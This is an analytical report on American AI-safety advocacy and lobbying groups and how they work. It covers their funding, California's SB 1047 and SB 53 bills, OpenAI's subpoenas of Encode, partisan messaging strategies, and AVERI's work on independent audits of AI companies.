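David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, argued in November 2025 that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces much of the money behind AI safety groups to a few effective altruist donors, including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn (Fortune, 2025). The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* raises a similar concern about Encode and the Secure AI Project, which promote AI laws in Republican states.

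The criticism about donors fits ARI fairly well. Moskovitz's money reaches it through Coefficient Giving, and Axios described Gastfriend as an effective altruist. The claim that distrust is manufactured has less support. In a Morning Consult poll of more than 2,200 registered voters, listed on ARI's *In the News* page, 71% favoured stricter rules or limits on building data centres. ARI commissioned the poll, so the wording may have favoured its position, but a few advocacy groups are unlikely to have created a majority that large.

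ARI replies that it is run "fully independently" of its donors. No public evidence contradicts this, and the claim is easier to check because ARI names its donors. But a group with five weeks of cash and one very large pledge has a strong reason to please the donor who made the pledge, even if that donor never gives an instruction. The ban on company money also has a limit, since Carson co-founded Public First Action, an advocacy group with linked election committees. Anthropic (2026) has given that group $40 million for public education and policy work.

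ARI's broad agenda makes it harder to tell whose interests come first. Open Philanthropy classed its grant to ARI under potential risks from advanced AI, while ARI presents itself to legislators as an advocate for workers, children and the general public. According to its 2024 tax return, ARI has no members or local chapters, so nobody outside the organisation can vote on its priorities. It depends on partners such as Common Sense Media to show that groups such as parents share its concerns.

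The FRONTIER Act could force ARI to choose, because its narrower pre-emption would leave states more freedom to protect children and consumers but would still displace their rules on catastrophic risk. Some of ARI's partners might accept that bargain, while groups that work only on frontier AI would lose the state laws they care about most. In the September letter, they avoided the choice by asking for both strong federal rules and full freedom for the states.

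## Encode: young campaigners and state bills

Encode is a small non-profit best known for its work on state laws, which ARI made a priority only in 2026. Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice in July 2020, when she was 15, to oppose the courts' use of biased algorithms. It later turned to frontier AI and co-sponsored two California bills on it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in 2025.

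### From bail algorithms to frontier AI

In 2018 California passed a law to replace cash bail with algorithms that estimate how risky it is to release a defendant before trial, but the bail industry forced a referendum on it. Revanur, then at high school in San Jose, came across the debate and decided that the algorithms would also do harm, according to Mic's *These young activists are battling all-knowing tech*. Voters rejected the law in November 2020. Bail companies had wanted the same result and had far more money, so the vote is poor evidence of the students' influence.

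Its members' youth helped Encode get noticed. They could claim to speak for people who would live with AI policy longer than most legislators. The Hindu called Revanur "the Greta Thunberg of AI", and she was the youngest person on Time magazine's first list of influential people in AI, according to Encode's *Sneha Revanur*. The group also had plenty of volunteers. By April 2023 it had given workshops to more than 15,000 students, according to InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*.

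Encode had much less money. InfluenceWatch lists its funders as Omidyar Network (which later also backed ARI), three organisations that mainly support young people, and individual donors. Encode also lacked technical standing. A high school student can explain why a bail algorithm is unfair, but legislators will probably ask someone else how much computing power should trigger a safety rule.

In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, Revanur described how her views had changed. At first, she thought the main danger was people trusting AI systems that did not work well enough. Friends who worried about catastrophic risk failed to persuade her otherwise. Then ChatGPT came out in her first year at university, and using it daily convinced her that she had badly underestimated the technology.

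Encode also gave up most of its volunteer network. Revanur had found it hard to turn unpaid students' calls to Congress into political results. She also doubted that she could honestly claim to speak for the public, whose views on AI are varied and often vague. Encode now brings in groups that already have a position, such as parents who blame AI companions for a child's death, and lets them speak for themselves. The Center for AI Policy, by contrast, spent its last months building a student network. Youth no longer made Encode unusual, since the Young People's Alliance, the Youth Power Project and the Center for Youth and AI all supported SB 53.

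In October 2025 Encode had only three full-time employees, and Revanur was not one of them because she was still a student. Encode's website lists seven staff in 2026, none of them an AI researcher. Like ARI, Encode has gained access partly by hiring people who already had it. Nathan Calvin, its general counsel, had worked on SB 1047 for one of the groups that co-sponsored the bill with Encode. Seve Christian, its California policy director, worked in the state legislature for seven years and was the lead legislative staffer for SB 53.

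### What a bill's sponsor does in California

In Congress, a bill's sponsor is the legislator who introduces it. In California, that legislator is called the "author", and the sponsor is the person or group that brought the author the idea or the text (Micheli 2024, *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*). *Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature* (LeBov and Micheli 2023), written by two experienced Sacramento lobbyists, describes a sponsor as practically an addition to the legislator's staff.

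The sponsor's work starts long before anyone introduces the bill. It has to define the problem, study earlier attempts to solve it and show why a lawsuit or a new regulation would not be enough. It drafts the text and a fact sheet, then looks for a legislator to author the bill, with alternatives ready in case its first choice refuses. LeBov and Micheli consider this much harder than lobbying for or against a bill that already exists.

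Once the bill is public, the sponsor gathers supporters, meets committee staff and chooses witnesses, who have about two minutes to make their case. Most committee members have made up their minds before the hearing, so the earlier meetings matter more than the testimony. The sponsor also helps negotiate amendments with opponents and keeps in touch with the governor's staff. After a veto, it must decide whether to try again, and with what changes.

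All this is a legislative subsidy in Hall and Deardorff's sense, and it resembles their matching grant because the bill's author has to put in effort too. In *Groups as Lawmakers*, Kroeger (2022) found that 40% of the bills introduced in California from 1993 to 2014 listed an outside sponsor, as did more than 60% of those that became law. So a bill with a sponsor was more than twice as likely to pass as one without. Groups may simply pick bills with good prospects, but the link remained when Kroeger compared otherwise similar bills.

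Naming a sponsor is voluntary, however. KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law* reports that the official record undercounts outside sponsorship because legislators dislike admitting that an outsider wrote their bill. No one has to record what a named sponsor did, either, so Encode's part in the two AI bills is hard to measure.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, authored both bills. SB 1047 had three sponsors: Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action, whose director wanted to "hold Big Tech accountable", according to Wiener's office.

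The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, put the computing threshold at about ten times the amount used for any model then in existence. Before training a model, developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut it down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million in damage. The analysis rejected the charge that the bill created a licensing system, and pointed out that companies already claimed to do similar risk assessments.

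According to Revanur, Encode helped recruit labour unions and Hollywood actors and coordinated letters of support. Elon Musk and the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton backed the bill. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reported that OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, also opposed it. The state Senate had passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly approved the bill by 49 to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024).

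Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and said that regulation should be based on evidence about how AI was developing. But he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and appointed a group of experts to advise on what to do.

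LeBov and Micheli note that a sponsor may start with a strong bill to leave room to compromise, but that this can also "paint a target on the bill". The strength of SB 1047 arguably had both effects. Revanur recalls that the word "liability" was enough to provoke opposition, and concedes that the bill may have been too aggressive too soon.

### What SB 53 kept

Wiener's next bill was much smaller at first. It protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing service called CalCompute, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53*. The Senate passed it 37 to 0. In June 2025 Newsom's experts published their report on transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener then added safety rules for frontier developers. In Encode's announcement, Calvin welcomed the expanded bill because it turned companies' voluntary commitments into law.

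The table compares the bill that Newsom vetoed with the one he signed. Both also included whistleblower protection and CalCompute.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main developers covered | Those whose models took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Those whose models took over 10²⁶ operations, with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required before training, with the ability to shut the model down | Published plan, which the developer must follow |
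| Release of a model | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | Allowed, with a public summary of risk assessments |
| Independent audits | Required | Not required; developers say how far they used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| State oversight | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing offices receive reports and suggest updates |
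| Large computing clusters | Operators check their customers | No rule |
| Maximum penalty for developers | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 1047, the first penalty for a model that cost $100 million to train could have reached $10 million. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty per violation for a company with $500 million in annual revenue is $1 million, or 0.2% of that revenue.

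SB 53 lost several of its stronger provisions only in its last weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists amendments that removed audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. The amendments also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, including outside testers and auditors.

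The coalition changed along with the bill's text. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor, while Encode and Economic Security California Action stayed. Anthropic supported SB 53 and contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which had opposed SB 1047 outright, said they would oppose SB 53 unless Wiener amended it further.

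The official list of supporters has 56 entries, but Encode appears three times under slightly different names. The list also includes the Center for AI Policy, which had stopped work three months earlier. Even so, the supporters include unions, parents' groups and privacy campaigners as well as AI safety organisations.

Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025, although it did not answer his main public objection to SB 1047. It kept the same computing threshold, and its revenue test narrowed its scope further. The trade associations made this point, quoting the governor's own experts on the danger of overlooking small developers. SB 53 did drop almost everything in SB 1047 that could stop or delay a model's release. The burden on companies therefore probably mattered more to Newsom than his veto message suggested, although the experts' report also gave him the evidence he had asked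 for.

### How much of the credit belongs to Encode

Revanur accepts that SB 53 did not pass against the odds. The release of AI models that reason through problems step by step had made policymakers in Sacramento more anxious, and she calls the experts' recommendations the "core bones" of the law. But she argues that SB 1047 helped it by building a coalition, getting legislators used to the idea of rules for frontier AI and prompting Newsom to appoint the experts.

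Her last point is the strongest. The legislature had already passed a stricter bill by a wide margin, so preparing legislators further can't have made much difference. Newsom was the one who had to change his mind, and without SB 1047 he would have had no veto to follow with an expert report. A large request that fails can also make a smaller one look reasonable. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique, and it is the reverse of ControlAI's approach. But Encode was one of three sponsors of SB 1047, and Wiener, an experienced senator, led both campaigns and took most of the political risk.

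Encode has a more specific claim to credit for the rules on models that companies use internally. Revanur says that industry wanted to remove these rules and that they survived mainly because Encode negotiated hard. The final text requires large developers to send the state a summary of their risk assessments of such models, normally every three months. The trade associations called that schedule unnecessary, which supports her account of industry's opposition. But the governor's experts had also called for oversight of internal testing, and the late amendments made the summaries confidential. The law protects employees who report dangers from internal use only if their job involves managing the risk of serious incidents.

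The sponsors and Wiener also avoided a broad exemption. OpenAI had written to Newsom's office asking that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. The law lets the state accept federal rules in place of its own only if they are at least as strict.

California would probably have passed some transparency law in 2025 without Encode, since the governor had a report recommending one and Anthropic was willing to support it. Encode's contribution is easier to see in the details of the wording, where a sponsor who understands frontier AI can notice that a small change exempts a whole class of models. Christian's move from Wiener's office makes even that contribution difficult to separate from Wiener's.

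### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while the sponsors were still negotiating over SB 53, a sheriff's deputy brought Calvin a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Encode also received one. Calvin said OpenAI wanted all his private communications about the bill, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, also received subpoenas for himself and his organisation. He said they amounted to a demand for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

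OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its legal dispute with Musk over its non-profit mission. Encode had filed a brief that supported some of Musk's arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that this brief, and funding that Encode had not "fully disclosed", raised the question of whether Encode was working with OpenAI's competitors. He called subpoenas a standard part of litigation. OpenAI also said it wanted to preserve evidence, according to The Decoder.

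OpenAI had reason to ask about Musk, who had also endorsed SB 1047, and Encode later called the company's concern about collusion reasonable. But financial records could have shown whether Musk funded the groups, and Johnston said he would have told OpenAI for free that Musk did not fund him. The demand for private messages about a state bill went much further, and it arrived while OpenAI was lobbying on that bill. This makes the groups' complaint of intimidation plausible, though it does not prove what OpenAI intended. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk.

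Encode replied that Musk did not fund it and that it would not hand over any documents. OpenAI had not responded by 10 October, when Calvin described the episode in a series of posts on X. He had waited until Newsom signed SB 53 because he did not want a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from the bill.

The harm to Encode therefore came first. One of its three full-time employees had to deal with a legal demand during the most important weeks of the campaign. Staff worried that OpenAI would obtain their conversations with legislators and had to take new security measures. The benefits came in October, too late to help SB 53. Calvin's posts received 6 million views, many people in AI heard of Encode for the first time, and OpenAI employees offered support.

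Encode probably gained more than it lost, but few small groups could count on the same result. Encode had its own lawyer, and a deputy arriving at dinner made a memorable story. A group that had to hire lawyers might spend much of its budget on them and get little attention. Company employees and congressional aides may also be less willing to speak in confidence to a group whose messages could end up in court, a loss that page views don't offset.

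Encode responded mildly in public afterwards, saying that OpenAI wanted to be a force for good and faced disproportionate criticism. When the 80,000 Hours interviewer suggested to Revanur that this looked like appeasement, she replied that Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists again in every state where it worked and needed to be able to negotiate with them.

### Illinois and the work after a bill passes

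OpenAI's position has since moved closer to Encode's. In late May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a bill that OpenAI supported. It would require independent audits of frontier developers, the provision that California had dropped. Revanur attributed OpenAI's shift mostly to employees who had begun to pay attention to the company's lobbying, and partly to outside critics who remained willing to talk. She thinks states copy one another because governors see from each new law that they can sign one and get credit for it. She says the work in California made it easier to pass New York's RAISE Act, which Encode also promoted.

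Encode usually takes something a few companies already do voluntarily and tries to make it compulsory for all of them. A bill of this kind is easier to pass, but its immediate effect is small, as Revanur admits. She thinks the Californian and New York laws are valuable mainly because they give two well-funded states some practice in regulating frontier AI, in case they need to act quickly later. A state gains that practice only if it hires people who understand the subject, so Encode has also worked on how the two states staff and enforce their laws.

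Much of Encode's other work is defensive. Adam Billen, one of its two executive directors, runs monthly calls to coordinate hundreds of allies against federal pre-emption. They include conservative family groups and Nashville singers who want to stop AI from copying their voices. Revanur says it is easier to unite such people against a common enemy than behind a common proposal. Encode did, however, sign ARI's September letter to Senate leaders, which made a common proposal.

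Under SB 53, California's emergency services office must begin reporting annually on serious AI incidents on 1 January 2027. The state's technology department must also start advising each year on whether the law still covers the right models and companies. These reports will be the first official indication of how much the state has learned from SB 53. The FRONTIER Act could override the incident rules soon afterwards if Congress passes it with its July wording.

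## Alliance for a Better Future and Guardrails Action: speaking to one political side

Encode works with allies from left and right, but some newer organisations address only one side. The Alliance for a Better Future (ABF) began in March 2026 and speaks to Republicans on behalf of conservative and family groups. Guardrails Action began that June and speaks to Democrats on behalf of progressives. Both want stronger AI rules, as ARI does, and differ from it mainly in their audience. A third organisation, the Alliance for Secure AI, addresses both sides with different messages.

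These groups expect legislators to judge an argument partly by who makes it. Few congressional offices have time to check a technical claim about AI. A legislator who thinks a group belongs to the other party may dismiss its request without considering it.

### Evidence that the messenger matters

Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003) tested party loyalty by showing American undergraduates either a very generous welfare plan or a very strict one. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the strict one. When students were told which party supported a plan, they mostly followed their own party, whatever the plan contained. They also believed they had judged the plan on its details.

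Arguments had more effect in a later study by Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023), which tested 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's view often moved people more than the message did, but the message was about as persuasive as it was for people who weren't told the leader's view. Both experiments studied members of the public, who don't have to answer to party leaders or donors, and neither was about AI.

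The evidence in AI policy comes from individual cases. A month after its launch, the campaign group Humans First relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives", according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. Its new leader was Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. She thought the group's original idea was good in theory but unworkable, because the left and right use different language and "operate in completely different ways".

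Humans First's new identity did not convince everyone. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that by August 2026 conservative outlets were disavowing the group and critics were calling it a left-aligned astroturf group (a fake grassroots campaign). People with anti-Trump signs had turned up at its protests against data centres.

Conservative journalists also look at donors. The Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality* examined a think tank in a conservative network. It listed $976,000 in grants from Coefficient Giving to the think tank and noted that Dustin Moskovitz had given $38 million to a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris.

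Partisan media evidently care who is speaking, but legislators may care less, at least when they already agree with the request. Opponents of the 2025 ban on state AI laws included Senator Bernie Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. The Senate then removed the ban almost unanimously.

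### Alliance for a Better Future

In *Fighting for a Better Future*, Brad Littlejohn, who works at the conservative think tank American Compass and chairs ABF's policy council, describes how ABF grew out of a group chat. Very few conservatives worked on AI policy in early 2025. That summer, many of those who did joined a group on the messaging app Signal to oppose the ban on state laws. They met in September to prepare for the next attempt and agreed on the slogan "no preemption without protection", meaning that Congress should displace state AI laws only if it passed strong protections of its own for families, workers and communities.

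They then planned a permanent organisation with Tim Estes, an AI entrepreneur and campaigner for children's online safety, who became its chairman. ABF launched on 23 March 2026, three days after the White House published its AI framework. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* described the framework as "light-touch" and unlikely to satisfy people who wanted strong rules.

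The members of the Alliance for a Better Future (ABF) include the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies, the Family Policy Alliance, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the American Principles Project. Nine organisations have seats on its policy council, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet that Heritage founded. ABF could start with its members' contacts, some of which they had spent decades building, whereas ControlAI had to introduce itself to every parliamentarian it approached.

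ABF leads with child safety. Its launch video shows parents testifying to Congress about harm chatbots did to their children. The other two parts of ABF's policy agenda cover workers and property rights, and American leadership in AI, including national security. Littlejohn rejects the idea that people must be for or against innovation. He compares good policy to the work of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which can't stop a river but can keep it from flooding towns.

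The emphasis on children suits this audience because Republicans had already passed laws on the subject, and conservatives who dislike regulation in general can still support a child protection law. Texas state senator Angela Paxton told Transformer that when the 2025 ban appeared, her first thought was that it would undo a child protection law the state had just passed. The Texas legislature would not meet again for two years.

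ABF planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026 on federal and state lobbying and on advertising. That is more than three times what ARI spent in 2024. Neither Axios' report on the launch nor Littlejohn's account names ABF's donors.

### ABF and Republican officials

Four days after the launch, the Family Policy Alliance (2026) announced that it would work with ABF on policy frameworks and advocacy tools for its Family Policy Councils around the country. ABF can reach many states at low cost by supplying material to these existing councils, whereas ARI's state programme needs a dozen new staff.

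In Congress, ABF endorsed the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The name is clearly meant to appeal to Trump and his supporters. In *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, published by the senator's office, Estes and ABF's chief executive, Janet Kelly, called the bill the strongest foundation Congress had yet produced and praised its careful handling of pre-emption. ABF would therefore accept a federal law that displaces state laws if the terms are good enough.

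ABF competes with other groups for the Republican audience. In January 2026 Americans for Prosperity gathered free-market groups behind temporary pre-emption in its *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026). In The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, Estes described the disagreement as one between "free-market extremists" and conservatives who put manufacturing jobs or human dignity first. *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026) reports that a White House correspondent counted four coalitions competing for the president's attention on AI, three of them united against the one that wanted to speed up development. Two months later the White House still chose a light-touch framework, although ABF's camp had more factions on its side.

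Republican interest did not lead to a federal law either. By mid-September, Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch" and Senator Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but senators expected neither bill to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Blackburn's bill had not become law. ABF had gained allies and a bill to support, but it is hard to identify a decision that it changed.

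The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. ABF's contacts will probably help less with the committees that write federal bills, but they will still help with the president, who can veto those bills, and in Republican states.

### Guardrails Action

Guardrails Action is a 501(c)(4) that lobbies against the AI industry. It started alongside the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded by the Democratic operatives Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix. The super PAC had about $5 million at its launch in June and hoped to raise $15 million, according to *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026). Wimbish reported in the American Prospect that its funders include the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors, the Working Families Party and current and former technology workers.

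Its main theme is the power of wealthy companies. Guardrails Alliance's *Who we are* describes a coalition of union members worried about jobs, parents worried about children, AI safety researchers, and progressives with long experience of fighting corporations. Adam Green, a founding board member of Guardrails Action, thinks the success of this message depends partly on who delivers it. He told Wimbish that Anthropic had more money to spend on candidates who favour regulation, but "doesn't have clean hands" when it criticises other AI companies.

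On 7 October 2026, Guardrails Action and other progressive groups sent candidates a letter with their demands on AI. They warned that politicians who did not commit to safety regulation would face "active, mobilized opposition" (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). The election was less than four weeks away, so few candidates had time to study a bill, but they could still promise to support safety regulation.

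That same day the Guardrails Alliance said it would spend $1.2 million against three candidates the industry's largest super PAC had backed. Two were Republicans, and the third was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whose opponent was a democratic socialist (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). In April another coalition, led by The Tech Oversight Project, had asked Gomez and other Democrats to disavow that super PAC's endorsement, partly because of its links to the Trump administration (The Tech Oversight Project, 2026, *COALITION LETTER*).

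Guardrails Action uses the threat of electoral opposition to give unwilling legislators a reason to change position. This differs from the legislative subsidy that Hall and Deardorff described, which gives willing legislators more time. The threat is most believable in districts where progressives can support a challenger, as they could against Gomez. It matters less to a Republican in a safe seat, who may even benefit from a teachers' union's opposition.

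Guardrails Action also shares its side of politics with other groups. According to Check My Ads, it joined unions, consumer groups and arts organisations in signing a letter to Senate leaders against a federal pre-emption bill. In July, former Obama and Biden officials started the American Innovation Policy Forum to define a centre-left view of AI before the 2028 election (Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026)). A group that addresses one party may soon have to decide which wing of it to address.

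### Alliance for Secure AI: different messages for each side

The Alliance for Secure AI is a non-profit that launched in June 2025 to teach the public, journalists and policymakers about advanced AI. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, is a political and communications strategist. In *Shifting the Narrative*, a rather promotional International Business Times article, he complains that companies sell AI as a miracle cure while few people ask what they might lose.

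That month it prepared advertisements opposing the ban on state laws, to run on Fox News streaming and Newsmax. The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) reported that they would remind conservatives that politicians on their own side, including Senator Ted Cruz, had once warned about superhuman AI "going rogue". Cruz was the ban's leading supporter, and viewers who would ignore an unknown non-profit might listen to him. The Senate voted four days after the Tribune's report, too soon for a new campaign to deserve much credit for the result.

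Other work by the Alliance for Secure AI could appeal to people on the left. In March 2026 it launched JobLoss.ai, a website that counts job cuts that employers attributed at least partly to AI. By April the count had passed 127,000, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Alliance for Secure AI*, though some employers may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The Alliance has also criticised Meta and OpenAI over harm to children, a complaint it can take to either party.

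| | Alliance for a Better Future | Guardrails Action | Alliance for Secure AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | March 2026 | June 2026 | June 2025 |
| Audience | Republicans and social conservatives | Democrats and progressives | Both, with separate messages |
| Leading subjects | Children and family | Corporate power and jobs | Loss of control, jobs, children |
| View of pre-emption | Acceptable with strong federal protections | Opposed a federal pre-emption bill | Opposed the 2025 ban and the 2026 draft |
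| Main pressure | Member groups' contacts, advertising | Threat of opposition at elections | Advertising, joint letters |

### What each party's voters want

Published polls suggest that voters in both parties want more rules. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, quotes the first two results in this table without giving the sample or the exact questions. The Guardrails Alliance quotes the third.

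| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep existing rules for AI security | 88% | 79% | 9 points |
| Add new regulations to protect society | 63% | 59% | 4 points |
| Government has done "too little" about AI | 77% | 53% | 24 points |

The gap is widest on the third question, perhaps because answering it means judging the government, and Republicans may hesitate to criticise a president of their own party. The gap is small on what the rules should be.

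ABF's own poll, conducted by OnMessage Public Strategies, found that 83% of voters were concerned about the development of AI and 81% supported government guardrails to protect consumers and children. ABF's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026) concluded that siding with "Big Tech over families" was politically toxic. The poll is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because few people will say they oppose protecting children, and it does not show how many voters would accept slower development or higher prices in return, or change their vote over the issue.

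If the parties' voters want similar things, an organisation does not need a different policy for each. It may still need different reasons.

### One message or several

Psychologists have found some evidence that tailored messages persuade people on other subjects. *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, tested arguments that appealed to the other side's values. Conservatives, for example, were more receptive to same-sex marriage when the argument described gay couples as proud and patriotic Americans than when it appealed to fairness. People rarely wrote such arguments unprompted, even when trying to persuade an opponent.

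Some conservative critics of AI already use such language. WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* reports that, at one conference, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller accused AI developers of betraying the human species, the nation and the faith, and of endangering children. Apart from the first charge, which is about extinction, these express the danger in terms of patriotism, religion and family.

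ControlAI does the opposite and shows the same statement to members of every British party. García Martínez found that party affected her meetings less than she had expected. A single message is also easier to defend, because a group that gives two audiences different accounts must expect them to be compared. But when she began, few British politicians had taken a side on extinction risk, and no party had made AI safety part of its identity. American groups now face a president who has called AI safety warnings a hoax.

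Groups on both sides of US politics can still sign the same text. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of shared principles. Its signatories include ControlAI, the Institute for Family Studies, which belongs to ABF, and the American Federation of Teachers, which funds the Guardrails Alliance. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, presented the signatories as a movement that crosses party lines. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Sanders and Bannon agreed in September to appear at the same "pro-human" event.

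Most of these signatories had already won their own audience's trust, so the declaration does not show that one messenger could have persuaded them all. It does suggest that a group can tailor its reasons to each side as long as its demand stays the same. The group can openly give conservatives and progressives different reasons to support a bill. If it told one side that the bill would pre-empt state laws and the other that it would not, it would lose the support of both as soon as they read the text. The Alliance for Secure AI stayed within this limit in its campaign against the 2025 ban, because its advertisements asked conservatives to oppose the same measure that Democrats opposed.

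### Whether child safety crowds out catastrophic risk

ABF's three policy areas include national security and democratic control of AI, but Littlejohn's summary does not mention extinction. If an office spends its limited time for AI on chatbots and children, it has less time for frontier models. A legislator who has passed a child safety law may also feel that he has dealt with AI.

The events of 2025 suggest the opposite. Concern for children gave Republicans a reason to defend state laws in general, and the Senate's vote also protected state rules on frontier AI. California passed SB 53 less than three months later, and could not have enforced it if the ban had survived. In her interview with Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, Revanur also valued a coalition that included grieving mothers and family-first conservatives.

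Bargaining over a federal law is more dangerous for groups that work on catastrophic risk than for ABF. ABF's slogan makes protection for families, workers and communities its condition for accepting pre-emption. ABF could therefore keep its promise while accepting a bargain like the FRONTIER Act's, which gives up mainly state rules on catastrophic risk.

ABF's members may take different positions from ABF. The Institute for Family Studies signed the September letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which warned of catastrophic risk, but ABF did not. Groups worried about extinction therefore have some conservative partners on that issue, though fewer than ABF's membership might suggest.

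### Whether the groups are fronts

Fortune reported that David Sacks called effective altruist funding for AI safety "propaganda money". The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* applies the charge to groups on the right. It argues that effective altruist donors built a fake grassroots movement, and that institutions without meaningful conservative representation would write and enforce the safety standards that Humans First wants.

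The second point deserves an answer even if the first is wrong. No matter who paid for the campaign, conservatives can reasonably ask who would write a safety standard. A bill could address this by specifying how officials choose the standard's authors and how Congress can overrule them.

"Front" describes ABF poorly. Heritage is decades older than effective altruism, and several members worked on children's online safety before ABF existed. Littlejohn's account of the Signal group is also plausible, though he has an obvious interest in telling it. But a sincere organisation can still depend on a donor whose priorities differ from its own, and outsiders cannot check whether ABF does while its donors remain unnamed.

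The Guardrails Alliance is more open about its politics. It names unions and progressive organisations among its funders, so Republicans are right to call it left-wing. Its spending against Gomez is some evidence that it does more than serve the Democratic Party.

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that the industry's main super PAC discloses its donors, while a rival that favours regulation receives money through a 501(c)(4) that doesn't have to. The industry's super PAC also funds a group that can keep its donors secret, so its record is only partly better. ABF could publish a list of its main supporters, as ARI has. But if the list included Moskovitz or another well-known Democratic donor, some Republicans would stop listening, which would hurt ABF more than a group whose access depends on technical expertise.

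## AVERI: expertise on one policy, independent audits

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is an American think tank that works on a single policy, independent safety audits of frontier AI companies. Its access depends more on technical knowledge than on party ties or members. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI as a policy researcher and adviser, co-founded it in 2025 and announced it on 15 January 2026.

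People who disagree about whether AI could cause extinction can still agree on audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage argues that companies should not audit themselves, whether AI is a normal technology or an unusually dangerous one. AVERI therefore has a wider range of possible allies than ControlAI, which has to convince people of the danger first.

### Money and staff

AVERI is a 501(c)(3) charity. At its launch it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to fund 14 staff for two years, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. The full budget works out to $6.5 million a year, about four times the Center for AI Policy's. At that rate, the money raised would have lasted about 14 months, or longer with the team of seven that Brundage described.

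AVERI's donors include Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures, the former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston, and Fathom, which promotes independent checks on AI. Current and former employees of frontier AI companies, none of them executives, have also given. No donor provides a majority of the money. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, has a commercial interest in audits because it insures AI and writes standards that require compliance checks.

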